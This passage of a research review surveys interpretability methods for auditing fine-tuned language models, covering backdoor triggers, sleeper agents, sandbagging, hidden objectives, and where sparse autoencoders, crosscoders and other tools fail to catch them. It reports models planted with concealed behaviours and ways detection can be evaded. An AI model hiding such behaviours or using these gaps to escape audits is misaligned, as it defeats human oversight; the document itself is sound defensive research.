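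The crosscoder also used the older L1 penalty on the total size of the latents, which Minder and colleagues had already shown to distort crosscoders. Kumar says a newer sparsity rule might narrow the gap. Kassem and colleagues' results for other narrowly fine-tuned models also count against a general verdict on crosscoders. Their redesigned crosscoder found latents that passed steering tests in all ten model organisms, while the earlier designs they tried succeeded in four to six.

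Kumar's experiment shows that, in a small model, a single latent trained on differences can activate most strongly on triggered inputs alone. Finding that latent required the trigger labels, because Kumar used them to score thousands of latents and chose the best. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning created a new direction, because strengthening an old feature also produces a difference along the old direction, and a difference dictionary would learn a latent for it. An auditor could compare that latent's decoder direction with those in the inherited dictionary, where a very close match would suggest an old feature.

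### Unchanged dictionaries on known backdoors

Neither Kumar nor Bricken and colleagues compared their method with an unchanged inherited dictionary. The closest test is in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), which applied published SAEs, without refitting, to backdoored versions of six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. The backdoors included jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, password locks and unsafe advice for users in one country.

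For each backdoor, the researchers ran 100 triggered prompts through the parent model and the backdoored model and ranked latents by how much their activations shifted. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then steered with these five on four backdoors not used to select them. Subtracting one latent reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96 percent and of the unsafe-advice backdoor by 79 percent. Steering with another suppressed the refusal backdoor completely. Adding a third made the model misclassify sentiment on 89 percent of prompts without the trigger.

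This is good evidence that old directions can control new backdoors when the auditor has the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose that many backdoors share one mechanism, a kind of switch between modes of behaviour. But they don't report a comparison with models fine-tuned on harmless data or any steering with random latents, so some of the recurring latents might reflect fine-tuning in general rather than backdoors.

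With a known trigger, an auditor can remove much of the ordinary effect of fine-tuning by subtracting twice. For each latent, the auditor measures how much the trigger raises it in the backdoored model and subtracts how much the same trigger raises it in the parent:

trigger effect = (f′ with trigger − f′ without) − (f with trigger − f without)

Suppose a deception latent averages 0.1 in the parent model, with or without the trigger. In the backdoored model, it averages 0.3 without the trigger and 5.3 with it. Its trigger effect is 5.0, which excludes the general rise of 0.2 from fine-tuning. A latent that only recognises the trigger phrase has a trigger effect of zero, so the auditor still has to trace how the phrase leads to the response.

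The shared latents also failed in some cases. For a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights, the best latent reduced the backdoor's success by only 42 percent, and a classifier built on the SAE's latents was barely better than chance at recognising triggered prompts (an AUC of 0.523). Another model learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and carried the association over to unrelated questions. None of the five shared latents controlled this reliably, but when the team ranked the latents again for that model, it found two that did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. The inherited dictionary did contain latents for this response, but an audit that relied on the list from other backdoors would have missed them.

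Mahmoud and colleagues compared their latents with directions taken from raw activations, a probe for misaligned behaviour, and a direction taken from the weight changes, but not with a refitted dictionary, a difference dictionary or a crosscoder. No study seems to have directly compared these last three methods with an unchanged dictionary on the same backdoors yet. Such a comparison would ideally include backdoors that the unchanged dictionary handles badly, since success on an easy backdoor wouldn't show what refitting adds.

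### When the auditor lacks the trigger

Every success with SAEs so far has depended on someone supplying the trigger, either in the prompts or in the dictionary's training data. Once the trigger is present, a backdoor may not be hard to detect. In its work on probes for sleeper agents, Anthropic found that the models' middle layers clearly represented whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. In some cases this was the largest source of variation between coding questions with and without the trigger. Anthropic cautions that the way it inserted the backdoors may have made the signal unusually clear. Even so, for backdoors like these, not having the trigger is a bigger obstacle than using a dictionary inherited from the base model.

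One way to recover a trigger is to make the model repeat its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted sleeper agents with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The models often continued with memorised examples from the backdoor training, including the trigger. The researchers sampled 510 outputs per model, extracted recurring strings, and ranked them by their effects on attention and on the model's predictions. Their scanner recovered working triggers for 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code.

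The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because part of it often works. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. The study also mainly covers fixed phrases, but a trigger can be a topic or a tone, which has no single string to recover.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for prompts near triggers of that kind. The method fine-tunes a clean reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks those prompts by how much the activations still differ. The reference has learned the suspect's ordinary changes but not its backdoor, so the largest differences should occur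 near the trigger.

In one test, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger it, but their average difference was 6 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, and the average for prompts about obsession with other fictional series was 2.7 above. An auditor could have guessed the theme from these two groups and then written prompts to test it. The test somewhat favours the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers among the 518 they ranked.

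The highest-ranked prompts would also be useful inputs for an inherited dictionary. Ranking latents by how much they differ from the parent's on these prompts might reveal which old features the backdoor has started to use, even before the auditor finds the exact trigger. If the latents barely change on prompts where the models' activations differ a lot, the auditor should look for the change in the reconstruction error.

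An arbitrary password is harder to find because it has no related topics, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to come close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate such a trigger from a general set of prompts. Memory extraction might still recover the password, but only if the model repeats the relevant training examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

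## Auditing when the hidden behaviour is unknown

Wang and colleagues began their audit of GPT-4o with 44 prompts that drew out malicious answers and a grader that detected them. An auditor who receives a model with no known fault has neither. The auditor can still rank latents by activation shift, but has to choose the text without knowing what the model does wrong. The fine-tuning examples are a fair substitute for the prompts if the auditor has them. Without a grader, the auditor can't score steering tests and has to read the steered answers for something odd.

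It is also hard to know when to stop, because finding nothing could mean that the model is harmless or that the search was poor. To measure how often such searches succeed, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and hand it to an auditor who doesn't know what they planted.

### AuditBench and its SAE tool

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and rarely reveals it when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one kind of model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else.

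The auditor is also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers call the investigator agent. It can always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Each configuration gets 16 runs per target, or 896 audits in all. Accepting any of ten guesses is lenient, since a real auditor would have to work out which one was right.

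The SAE tool uses a dictionary that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the direct parent of all 56 models. The tool runs the target on 50 fixed prompts, such as "What would you say if you could be completely transparent?", and records the activations at layer 50. For each token, it keeps the 50 most active latents and Goodfire's descriptions of them. If each prompt and its system message total 40 tokens, this produces 100,000 entries, far too many for an agent to read.

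Two filters shorten the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discards latents whose descriptions concern syntax or other low-level properties of text. It then scores each token from 0 to 1 on whether its latents share a theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. The agent receives the shortened list but can't choose the prompts, so it can't run the SAE again on a subject that looks suspicious.

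### How much the tool helped

With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the SAE tool brought little benefit on any type of target model, so its success rate was at best slightly above that of chat alone. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best existing tool that reads or changes a model's internals reached 44 percent on the same benchmark, which is a firmer upper limit for the SAE tool. The two studies' figures differ somewhat, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some models after finding an error in the training data.

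The SAE tool did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of one such model with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

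This example is less convincing than it looks, because the model was one of 12 that the researchers used to tune the tool's second filter. The tool's prompts also include questions to an AI about its secrets and real purpose, which could activate latents for AI oversight in any of the 56 models, or in the parent. If those latents appeared on every list, the tool would steer the agent towards AI regulation whether or not the model had a bias about it. Comparing the lists across models would show whether this happens.

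In the online discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader took the results as real evidence against using interpretability for audits. The models had been trained to resist questioning but not to hide anything from tools that read activations, and those tools still mostly failed to do better. Another reader replied that the results are mainly evidence against current tools, and much weaker evidence against reading activations in general. The second view seems fairer for SAEs, because they could have failed for several reasons and the study examined only some of them.

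Sheshadri and colleagues tested settings of the second filter and studied how the agent used each tool's output. They did not try another dictionary or other prompt sets for the SAE in the full audits, and they did not give the agent readings from the parent model.

### Was it the dictionary?

Some of the failures could occur because the dictionary was trained before the mechanism behind the hidden behaviour existed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that a hidden behaviour can leave a usable trace in reconstruction error. The researchers planted three harmless objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, including promoting a made-up dessert brand. They then trained a small SAE on the part of the activations that a dictionary shared across other models failed to reconstruct. Using this SAE to suppress the planted objectives reduced their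 expression from 100 percent to zero. But the researchers had collected the activations from text in which the models were already pursuing the objectives, which an auditor who did not suspect those objectives could not have done.

Other results from *AuditBench* suggest that the dictionary was not the only problem. The paper also tested the logit lens on whole activations instead of single latents, using the same layer and 50 prompts as the SAE tool but no dictionary. This also helped the agent little. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, did better with those prompts at layer 40, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. So the activations contained information that the SAE tool did not convey, though the cause could be the dictionary, its descriptions, the filters or the choice of layer.

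The direct test would be to refit the SAE to each target model and rerun the audits. If the success rate rose sharply with everything else unchanged, the old dictionary would be the likely cause of the earlier failures.

### What the prompts could not bring out

None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The trigger was missing again, because general questions about an AI's secrets contain no sign that the user works at Anthropic. A different tool solved this by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the training method.

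An auditor could feed such invented messages to the SAE, but would already have learned the trigger from the messages themselves. The SAE would therefore be more useful for explaining the behaviour than for discovering it.

The choice of which tokens to read activations from may matter as much as the choice of prompts. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, the SAE tool reads activations on the prompts and not on the model's answers. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study of an open-source model that Anthropic had trained to deceive, found 43 latents whose activations differed between answers that concealed and answers that confessed. The difference appeared only when the author analysed the assistant's answers separately, and it disappeared when activations were averaged over whole conversations. The study had examples of both kinds of answer, so it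 doesn't show that an auditor could have found the 43 latents without such examples.

Some models may also display their behaviour too weakly for any prompt to reveal it reliably. For a smaller version of the benchmark based on Qwen3-14B, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each model to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than unmodified Qwen did. Only 7 of the 13 models passed. The SAE tool was tested on the Llama models, which all display their behaviours more than unmodified Llama does, but those behaviours can still be weak.

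The agent's success rate was 58.0 percent with the best tool, which uses a separate helper model to write 20 or 100 varied openings, with an optional hint from the agent. The target then continues each opening as plain text. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the three tools that later got such a helper, its success rate was 34.5 to 35.0 percent, no better than with chat. Most of the improvement therefore came from the helper, which the SAE tool did not have. A fairer comparison would let the same helper write prompts for the SAE tool.

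### What the filters throw away

To set the second filter, Sheshadri and colleagues tried eleven cut-offs on the 12 development models. They asked a judge that knew the true behaviour whether the remaining latents were strong evidence for it. A cut-off of 0.4 worked best, because lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens. This is a sensible way to choose a cut-off when the latents' descriptions are accurate.

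But a filter that requires a common theme tends to discard evidence of the mechanisms that an inherited dictionary represents badly. If the dictionary spreads a new direction over unrelated old latents, such as those for tax law, birdsong and German verbs, the filter would tend to treat them as noise and drop the token. The tuning test could not reveal this loss, because the judge would not have counted the three descriptions as evidence either.

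The first filter carries a similar risk. In chats, OpenAI's assistant persona latent was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If an automatic description were based on those examples, the latent might be labelled as formatting, and the filter would then remove it from every list. The researchers don't report testing this filter or the choice to keep 50 latents per token.

### No readings from the parent

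Keeping only the most active latents can leave out the ones that changed most. Suppose an audit keeps the top 50 latents on a token, and the 50th has a value of 2.0. A latent for manipulation that rises from 0.1 in the parent to 1.5 in the target is left out, even though this could be the largest shift in the dictionary. A latent for questions about AI ranks first with a value of 9.0, although its value is the same in both models.

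Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. After a team of auditors had failed to reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests, the researchers applied the same parent's dictionary to two such models. Latents for hedging, refusal and programming errors were among the most active. But on the same tests, the parent's own most active latent concerned refusing an unethical request, which an auditor could have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. A latent for admitting possible errors became more active on the tests in one of the sandbagging models, but it never ranked among the most active. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors, who had no access to the parent.

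In *AuditBench* the parent model is public, so adding its readings would take little more than a second run over the same prompts. The 56 models also provide an unusually good control. They all play the same fictional assistant and were trained not to confess, so subtracting the average of the models with other behaviours would remove much of what they share. In a real audit of a single model, the auditor would have at most the parent for comparison.

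Comparison with the parent has helped other methods on some of these models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed each weight matrix. It reports large gains on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but results near the baseline on models that learned it from example conversations. An SAE tool with readings from the parent might also help more with the first group than the second.

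### From a list of latents to the right guess

An agent can fail to use good evidence from a tool, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one of their examples, the model being audited cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool listed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never gave the model a problem on which it could cheat.

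The agent was only partly to blame, because a latent for programming contests identifies the subject but not what the model does wrong, and most models that write code would use it to some extent. A more experienced auditor might have given the model an impossible problem, since faking test results is a well-known fault. For a less familiar behaviour, the same kind of clue would leave many possibilities open. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the agent has to decide which of the many listed latents matter without knowing what it is looking for.

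The gap also appears with tools outside interpretability. Another tool gave the agent summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor. For models that grow more enthusiastic over a conversation, the summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent.

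The researchers ran two simpler tests to study the tools without the agent. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. If Sonnet finds strong evidence but Haiku fails to guess the behaviour, the hard part is forming the hypothesis. If Sonnet finds none, the problem is more likely to be in the prompts, the dictionary or the filters.

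For the SAE, however, both tests used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received latents from 50 prompts. The tests therefore don't quite measure the tool the agent had, and a poor score on one prompt would be weak evidence about the other 49. Running the informed judge on the full list would show how often the agent received the evidence but missed it.

### An audit in which interpretability helped

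An earlier experiment is more encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that audited it discovered the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

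Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search engine were key to winning. In one audit, an agent used the interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. The task gave agents many such behaviours to find. Shenoy and colleagues count 52 in an open-source copy of the model, all serving one hidden objective, whereas each model in *AuditBench* has only one behaviour to find. Anthropic had also developed its agents on this task, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

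These agents could check leads against the training data, which the agents in *AuditBench* could not do. The result supports using inherited dictionaries only to the extent that the tools relied on an SAE trained before the model acquired its objective.

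## Tools that look beyond the inherited dictionary

When the inherited dictionary turns up nothing, or only latents that account for part of a behaviour, the auditor can try a method that relies on the dictionary less or not at all. Some of these methods need only the base and fine-tuned models and some text, while others require training a new dictionary on hundreds of millions of tokens, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take less compute.

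### Comparing errors token by token

An auditor who has encoded both models' activations already has both reconstruction errors, e for the parent and e′ for the fine-tuned model. On each token, the auditor can compare the change in error with the whole change in the activation:

r = ‖e′ − e‖² / ‖x′ − x‖²

If r is close to 0, the old latents capture nearly all of the change on that token. A value near 1 usually means that they miss most of it, but r is not a true share and can exceed 1. In the earlier example, fine-tuning pushed an activation along a latent's direction from 0.4 to 0.746, past the latent's threshold of 0.5. The error then changes by 0.4 and the activation by only 0.346, so r is 1.34, even though the dictionary isn't missing a latent. The auditor can recognise this case because e′ − e points opposite to the direction of a latent that has just switched on.

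Comparing errors token by token can reveal rare changes that an average would hide. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component of length 3 to the error on 10 tokens out of 10,000, and the errors on all the other tokens differ by about 0.5 in no consistent direction. The new component contributes only 0.003 to the average of e′ − e, less than the roughly 0.005 left by the noise. Sorting the tokens by the length of e′ − e puts the ten affected ones at the top. The auditor can read the passages they come from for a common subject or phrase, then steer the parent with the average e′ − e over those ten tokens to see whether the behaviour appears.

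The overall size of the error is a much poorer guide, and it can even fall after fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) measured this with a different tool, which rebuilds an activation from a written description of it. The tool was trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied to 20 versions of that model, each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. On prompts about the secret, fine-tuning typically moved the activations by 30 percent of the normal variance between prompts. Yet the tool explained about 10 percentage points more of the variance than it did for the original model, so an auditor who looked only for a rise in error would have passed all 20 models.

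On neutral prompts, the activations of the same models typically moved by only 9 percent of that variance. Comparing errors therefore works best on text close to the subject of the fine-tuning, if the auditor can guess the subject. The comparison can reveal a new direction at the SAE's layer on text that activates it, but not a change in later layers or a new rule that connects two old latents.

### Reading the difference without a dictionary

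The auditor can also read x′ − x directly, without the SAE. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the middle-layer activations, separately for each of the first five tokens. The average includes the change in error as well as the change in latents, so it can contain a direction that the inherited dictionary lacks.

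To read these vectors, they used the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words so that the model tends to output the word the vector most resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model with each vector. One model had picked up a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and Patchscope's top ten tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer was about cat coffee.

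The researchers then gave the readings to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. They had fine-tuned most of the organisms to treat false facts as true. The others were emergently misaligned, concealed a secret word or expressed a love of cats. A grader scored the agent's description of each organism from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
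|---|---:|---:|
| Readings and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar. For an emergently misaligned model, the agent needed only to name the subject of the training data or notice bad advice. Still, the readings made far more difference than extra questions did.

The method also works without the direct parent, the chat model that the developer fine-tuned. In a test on five planted facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the readings came from comparing the fine-tuned model with the raw base model, even though the difference then included all of chat training. This is useful because many auditors have access to the base model but not to the direct parent.

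An inherited SAE is least reliable on the first few tokens, where these traces are easy to read, because unusually large activations cluster there. An auditor who drops those tokens to improve the reconstruction score may discard some of the best evidence. It would be better to split the average difference into its decoded part and its error part and apply Patchscope to each. If the fine-tuning subject appears only in the error part, the dictionary doesn't capture it.

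### Why the traces may be artificially clear

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject on every input. To test this, they took the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the parent model's. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and fell on ordinary web text in two of them.

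The control was the difference between the parent's activations on two random tokens, because later layers may ignore a random vector. Replacing activations along these differences had almost no effect, except in the Gemma model, whose activations had changed a lot. An auditor who steers with an average error difference could build a similar control from the difference between the errors on two random tokens.

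More varied training data weakens the traces, as expected if overfitting causes them. For models trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding 4,000 samples of web text made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Most of the models still learned the false fact fairly well, although one small Llama model learned it less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and training a model for a broad domain such as medicine left a partial one.

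The 91 percent therefore applies to models fine-tuned on only one subject. Many developers mix in general data for ordinary reasons, which would unintentionally remove much of the evidence. The same caveat applies to the audits with inherited dictionaries, which also mostly used narrowly fine-tuned models.

A backdoor is also likely to escape this method, because random web text rarely contains the trigger.

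### Crosscoders and false new latents

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from two models at once. It encodes both activations on a token into a single list of latents, f, and decodes that list twice:

x̂ = Df + c

x̂′ = D′f + c′

Each latent has one activation value but two decoder directions, d for the parent and d′ for the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, training should leave d with almost no length. The relative decoder norm measures this:

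ρ = ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

A value near 0.5 indicates a latent that both models use, and a value near 1 indicates one that only the fine-tuned model seems to use.

In early crosscoders, many latents that seemed new to the fine-tuned model were not. The sparsity penalty on each latent was its activation times the summed lengths of its two directions, f × (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖). This could shrink d, the parent's direction, to zero for a feature that the parent used only weakly. Minder and colleagues identified a second fault, which they call latent decoupling. Suppose a feature has activation 1 in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. Training can therefore settle on the pair, and the auditor then sees one feature appear and another vanish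 when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

They developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the parent's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f d′ − x‖²

Dividing the feature's best-fitting multiple for the parent by its best-fitting multiple for the fine-tuned model gives a ratio near 0 if the parent lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. Repeating the fit on the parent's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two contains an overlooked feature.

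Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. With the old penalty, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. A crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, produced very few falsely exclusive latents. Because the rule limits how many latents can be active, training avoids using two latents where one shared latent would do. The remaining chat-only latents responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and certain kinds of harmful request.

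Latent scaling could help an auditor who never trains a crosscoder. The auditor could take a latent from a refitted dictionary and fit it to the parent's activations and to the inherited SAE's error on them. A good fit to the error would suggest that the parent already had the feature and the inherited dictionary had missed it. Minder and colleagues leave applying latent scaling to other kinds of dictionary for future work, so the auditor would have to validate it first.

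Even a well-trained crosscoder can't establish that fine-tuning created a direction, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the parent represents danger only in descriptions of accidents, and the fine-tuned model uses the same direction to represent danger in every request for advice. Each latent has a single activation value for both models, so the crosscoder needs a separate latent for the requests, whose decoder vector for the parent has almost no length. Fine-tuning has changed only when the direction is active, but the separate latent makes the direction look new. To check whether it is new, the auditor still has to steer the parent with it or look for a close match among the inherited latents.

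### Making small changes count

Joint training has another weakness, which matters more for narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of latents per token, and training assigns them to the features that most reduce the two models' combined error. A shared feature of strength 3 removes 9 from each model's squared error, or 18 in total. A new feature of strength 0.6, present only in the fine-tuned model, removes 0.36. Even a shared feature of strength 0.5 removes more than that, so the new feature may never get a latent, even if it has a large effect on behaviour, which the training loss doesn't measure.

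Stage-wise refitting and difference dictionaries, which researchers have tried on backdoors, are two ways around this. Kassem and colleagues instead changed the crosscoder. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20 percent of its latents for features that both models share, and adds a loss for the difference between the models that only the other 80 percent can reduce:

L = ‖(x′ − x) − (D′ − D)f*‖²

Here f* is the list of latents with the shared ones set to zero. Shared features still help reconstruct each model, but they can't account for the difference between the models. This loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights damaged the reconstruction.

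Kassem and colleagues also chose training text that makes the difference between the models larger. They had the parent answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain some of the behaviour it learned, so the auditor doesn't have to know what to ask about. The answers supplied about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens, and the rest came from web text, chat data and the fine-tuning data itself. When they left out the fine-tuning data in two cases, they found much the same latents, so an auditor who has only the models may still be able to use the method.

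### How well Delta-Crosscoder worked

Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with planted false facts, one with a secret word and one with a love of cats. For each model, they examined the three latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if steering with a latent and reading the passages that most activated it linked that latent to the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next best method, an earlier crosscoder that also reserves shared latents, succeeded on six. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper reports five successes in its comparison but four in its later summary. A version with 400 active latents succeeded on four.

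The criterion was lenient in some cases. Steering with the latent for the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and in the parent model it increased talk of animals in general. The latents for the secret word "gold" made the model cautious or prone to riddles but didn't make it say the word. The word appeared only in the passages that activated one of these latents.

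The emergent misalignment results are more convincing. One latent raised misalignment when researchers added it to either the parent or the fine-tuned model, so the parent could already respond to it. A second latent controlled refusal. Adding it made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. An auditor who searched only for latents that cause malicious answers could have missed this second change.

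To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering test. This result is reassuring, but the test was too easy. When the models are identical, x′ − x is zero on every token, so the extra loss gives the crosscoder nothing to learn. Comparing a parent with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would be a better test, because the auditor needs to know how often ordinary changes produce suspicious-looking latents.

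The gap between a real change and no change may also be narrow. Kassem and colleagues report a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, for the most extreme latent in one of the runs without fine-tuning data. That would make its direction about 11 percent longer in one model than in the other, compared with about 3 percent for the most extreme latent in the identical copies. A latent with a relative decoder norm near 0.5 can still differ between the models, because its two directions can have nearly equal lengths but point different ways. Comparing the directions themselves would help detect this.

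All the dictionary methods in the comparison were crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues criticise the search through 1,000 inherited latents in the GPT-4o audit as slow, but they didn't run such a search on their ten models. Their results therefore show an improvement over other crosscoders, but not whether an inherited SAE would have found the same behaviours.

In the Delta-Crosscoder paper's comparison with the Activation Difference Lens, the two methods got similar grades for emergent misalignment and false facts and perfect grades for the secret word, but the lens did better on the cat-loving model. The comparison used the lens's best published grades, which came from tests where an agent could question the models, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only fixed outputs. Since the lens needs no training, an auditor should probably try it first. The main reason to train a Delta-Crosscoder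 afterwards is to get separate latents, which the auditor can label and steer one at a time.

### Turning activations into text

Other tools describe activations in words. Activation oracles, which are among the tools in *AuditBench*, answer questions about the activations they receive. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles trained on a mix of tasks, such as interpreting system prompts and predicting the surrounding text, can answer questions about fine-tuned models whose activations they never saw in training.

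Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for example answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the result match the original. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the reward is

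reward = −2 × (1 − cos(x, x̂))

which is 0 for a perfect match in direction and −2 for a vector at right angles.

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of its own latents, whereas an NLA can describe it in any words. This helped in an auditing game that Anthropic had earlier given to AI agents. In the original game, interpretability tools had helped mainly by leading the agents to the bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version in which the agents had no access to that data. Agents with NLAs found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without them succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools, including SAEs. Anthropic had trained both the SAEs and the NLAs on generic text only. The test covered one model with one planted motivation, and even the agents with NLAs usually failed.

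Auditors can also inherit text tools, such as an NLA trained on the parent model. Its verbalizer was never trained to describe directions that fine-tuning created, so it may describe the nearest familiar thing instead. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs trained on the parent still reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models about as well as before. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explained variance fell by 24 to 39 percentage points on prompts about the secret word. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, the parent's NLA was useless.

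Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer the difference x′ − x, although NLAs are trained only on whole activations. For most of the models with a secret word, at least some descriptions contained it. The best positions came before the user's prompt, in text that is the same in every conversation, so the auditor needed no special questions. However, the NLA mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret was, so a striking word is weak evidence unless the auditor compares it with descriptions from other models. Further training on differences raised the share of the Qwen NLA's descriptions that named the right word from 9.2 to 35.8 percent on models it had not trained on.

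Emergent misalignment was harder to identify because the auditor had to infer a general tendency from the descriptions. The researchers gave an agent the outputs of several tools and graded its account of three misaligned Qwen models on a scale of 1 to 5. Only an agent that worked without these tools could question the models.

| Fine-tuning data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
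|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

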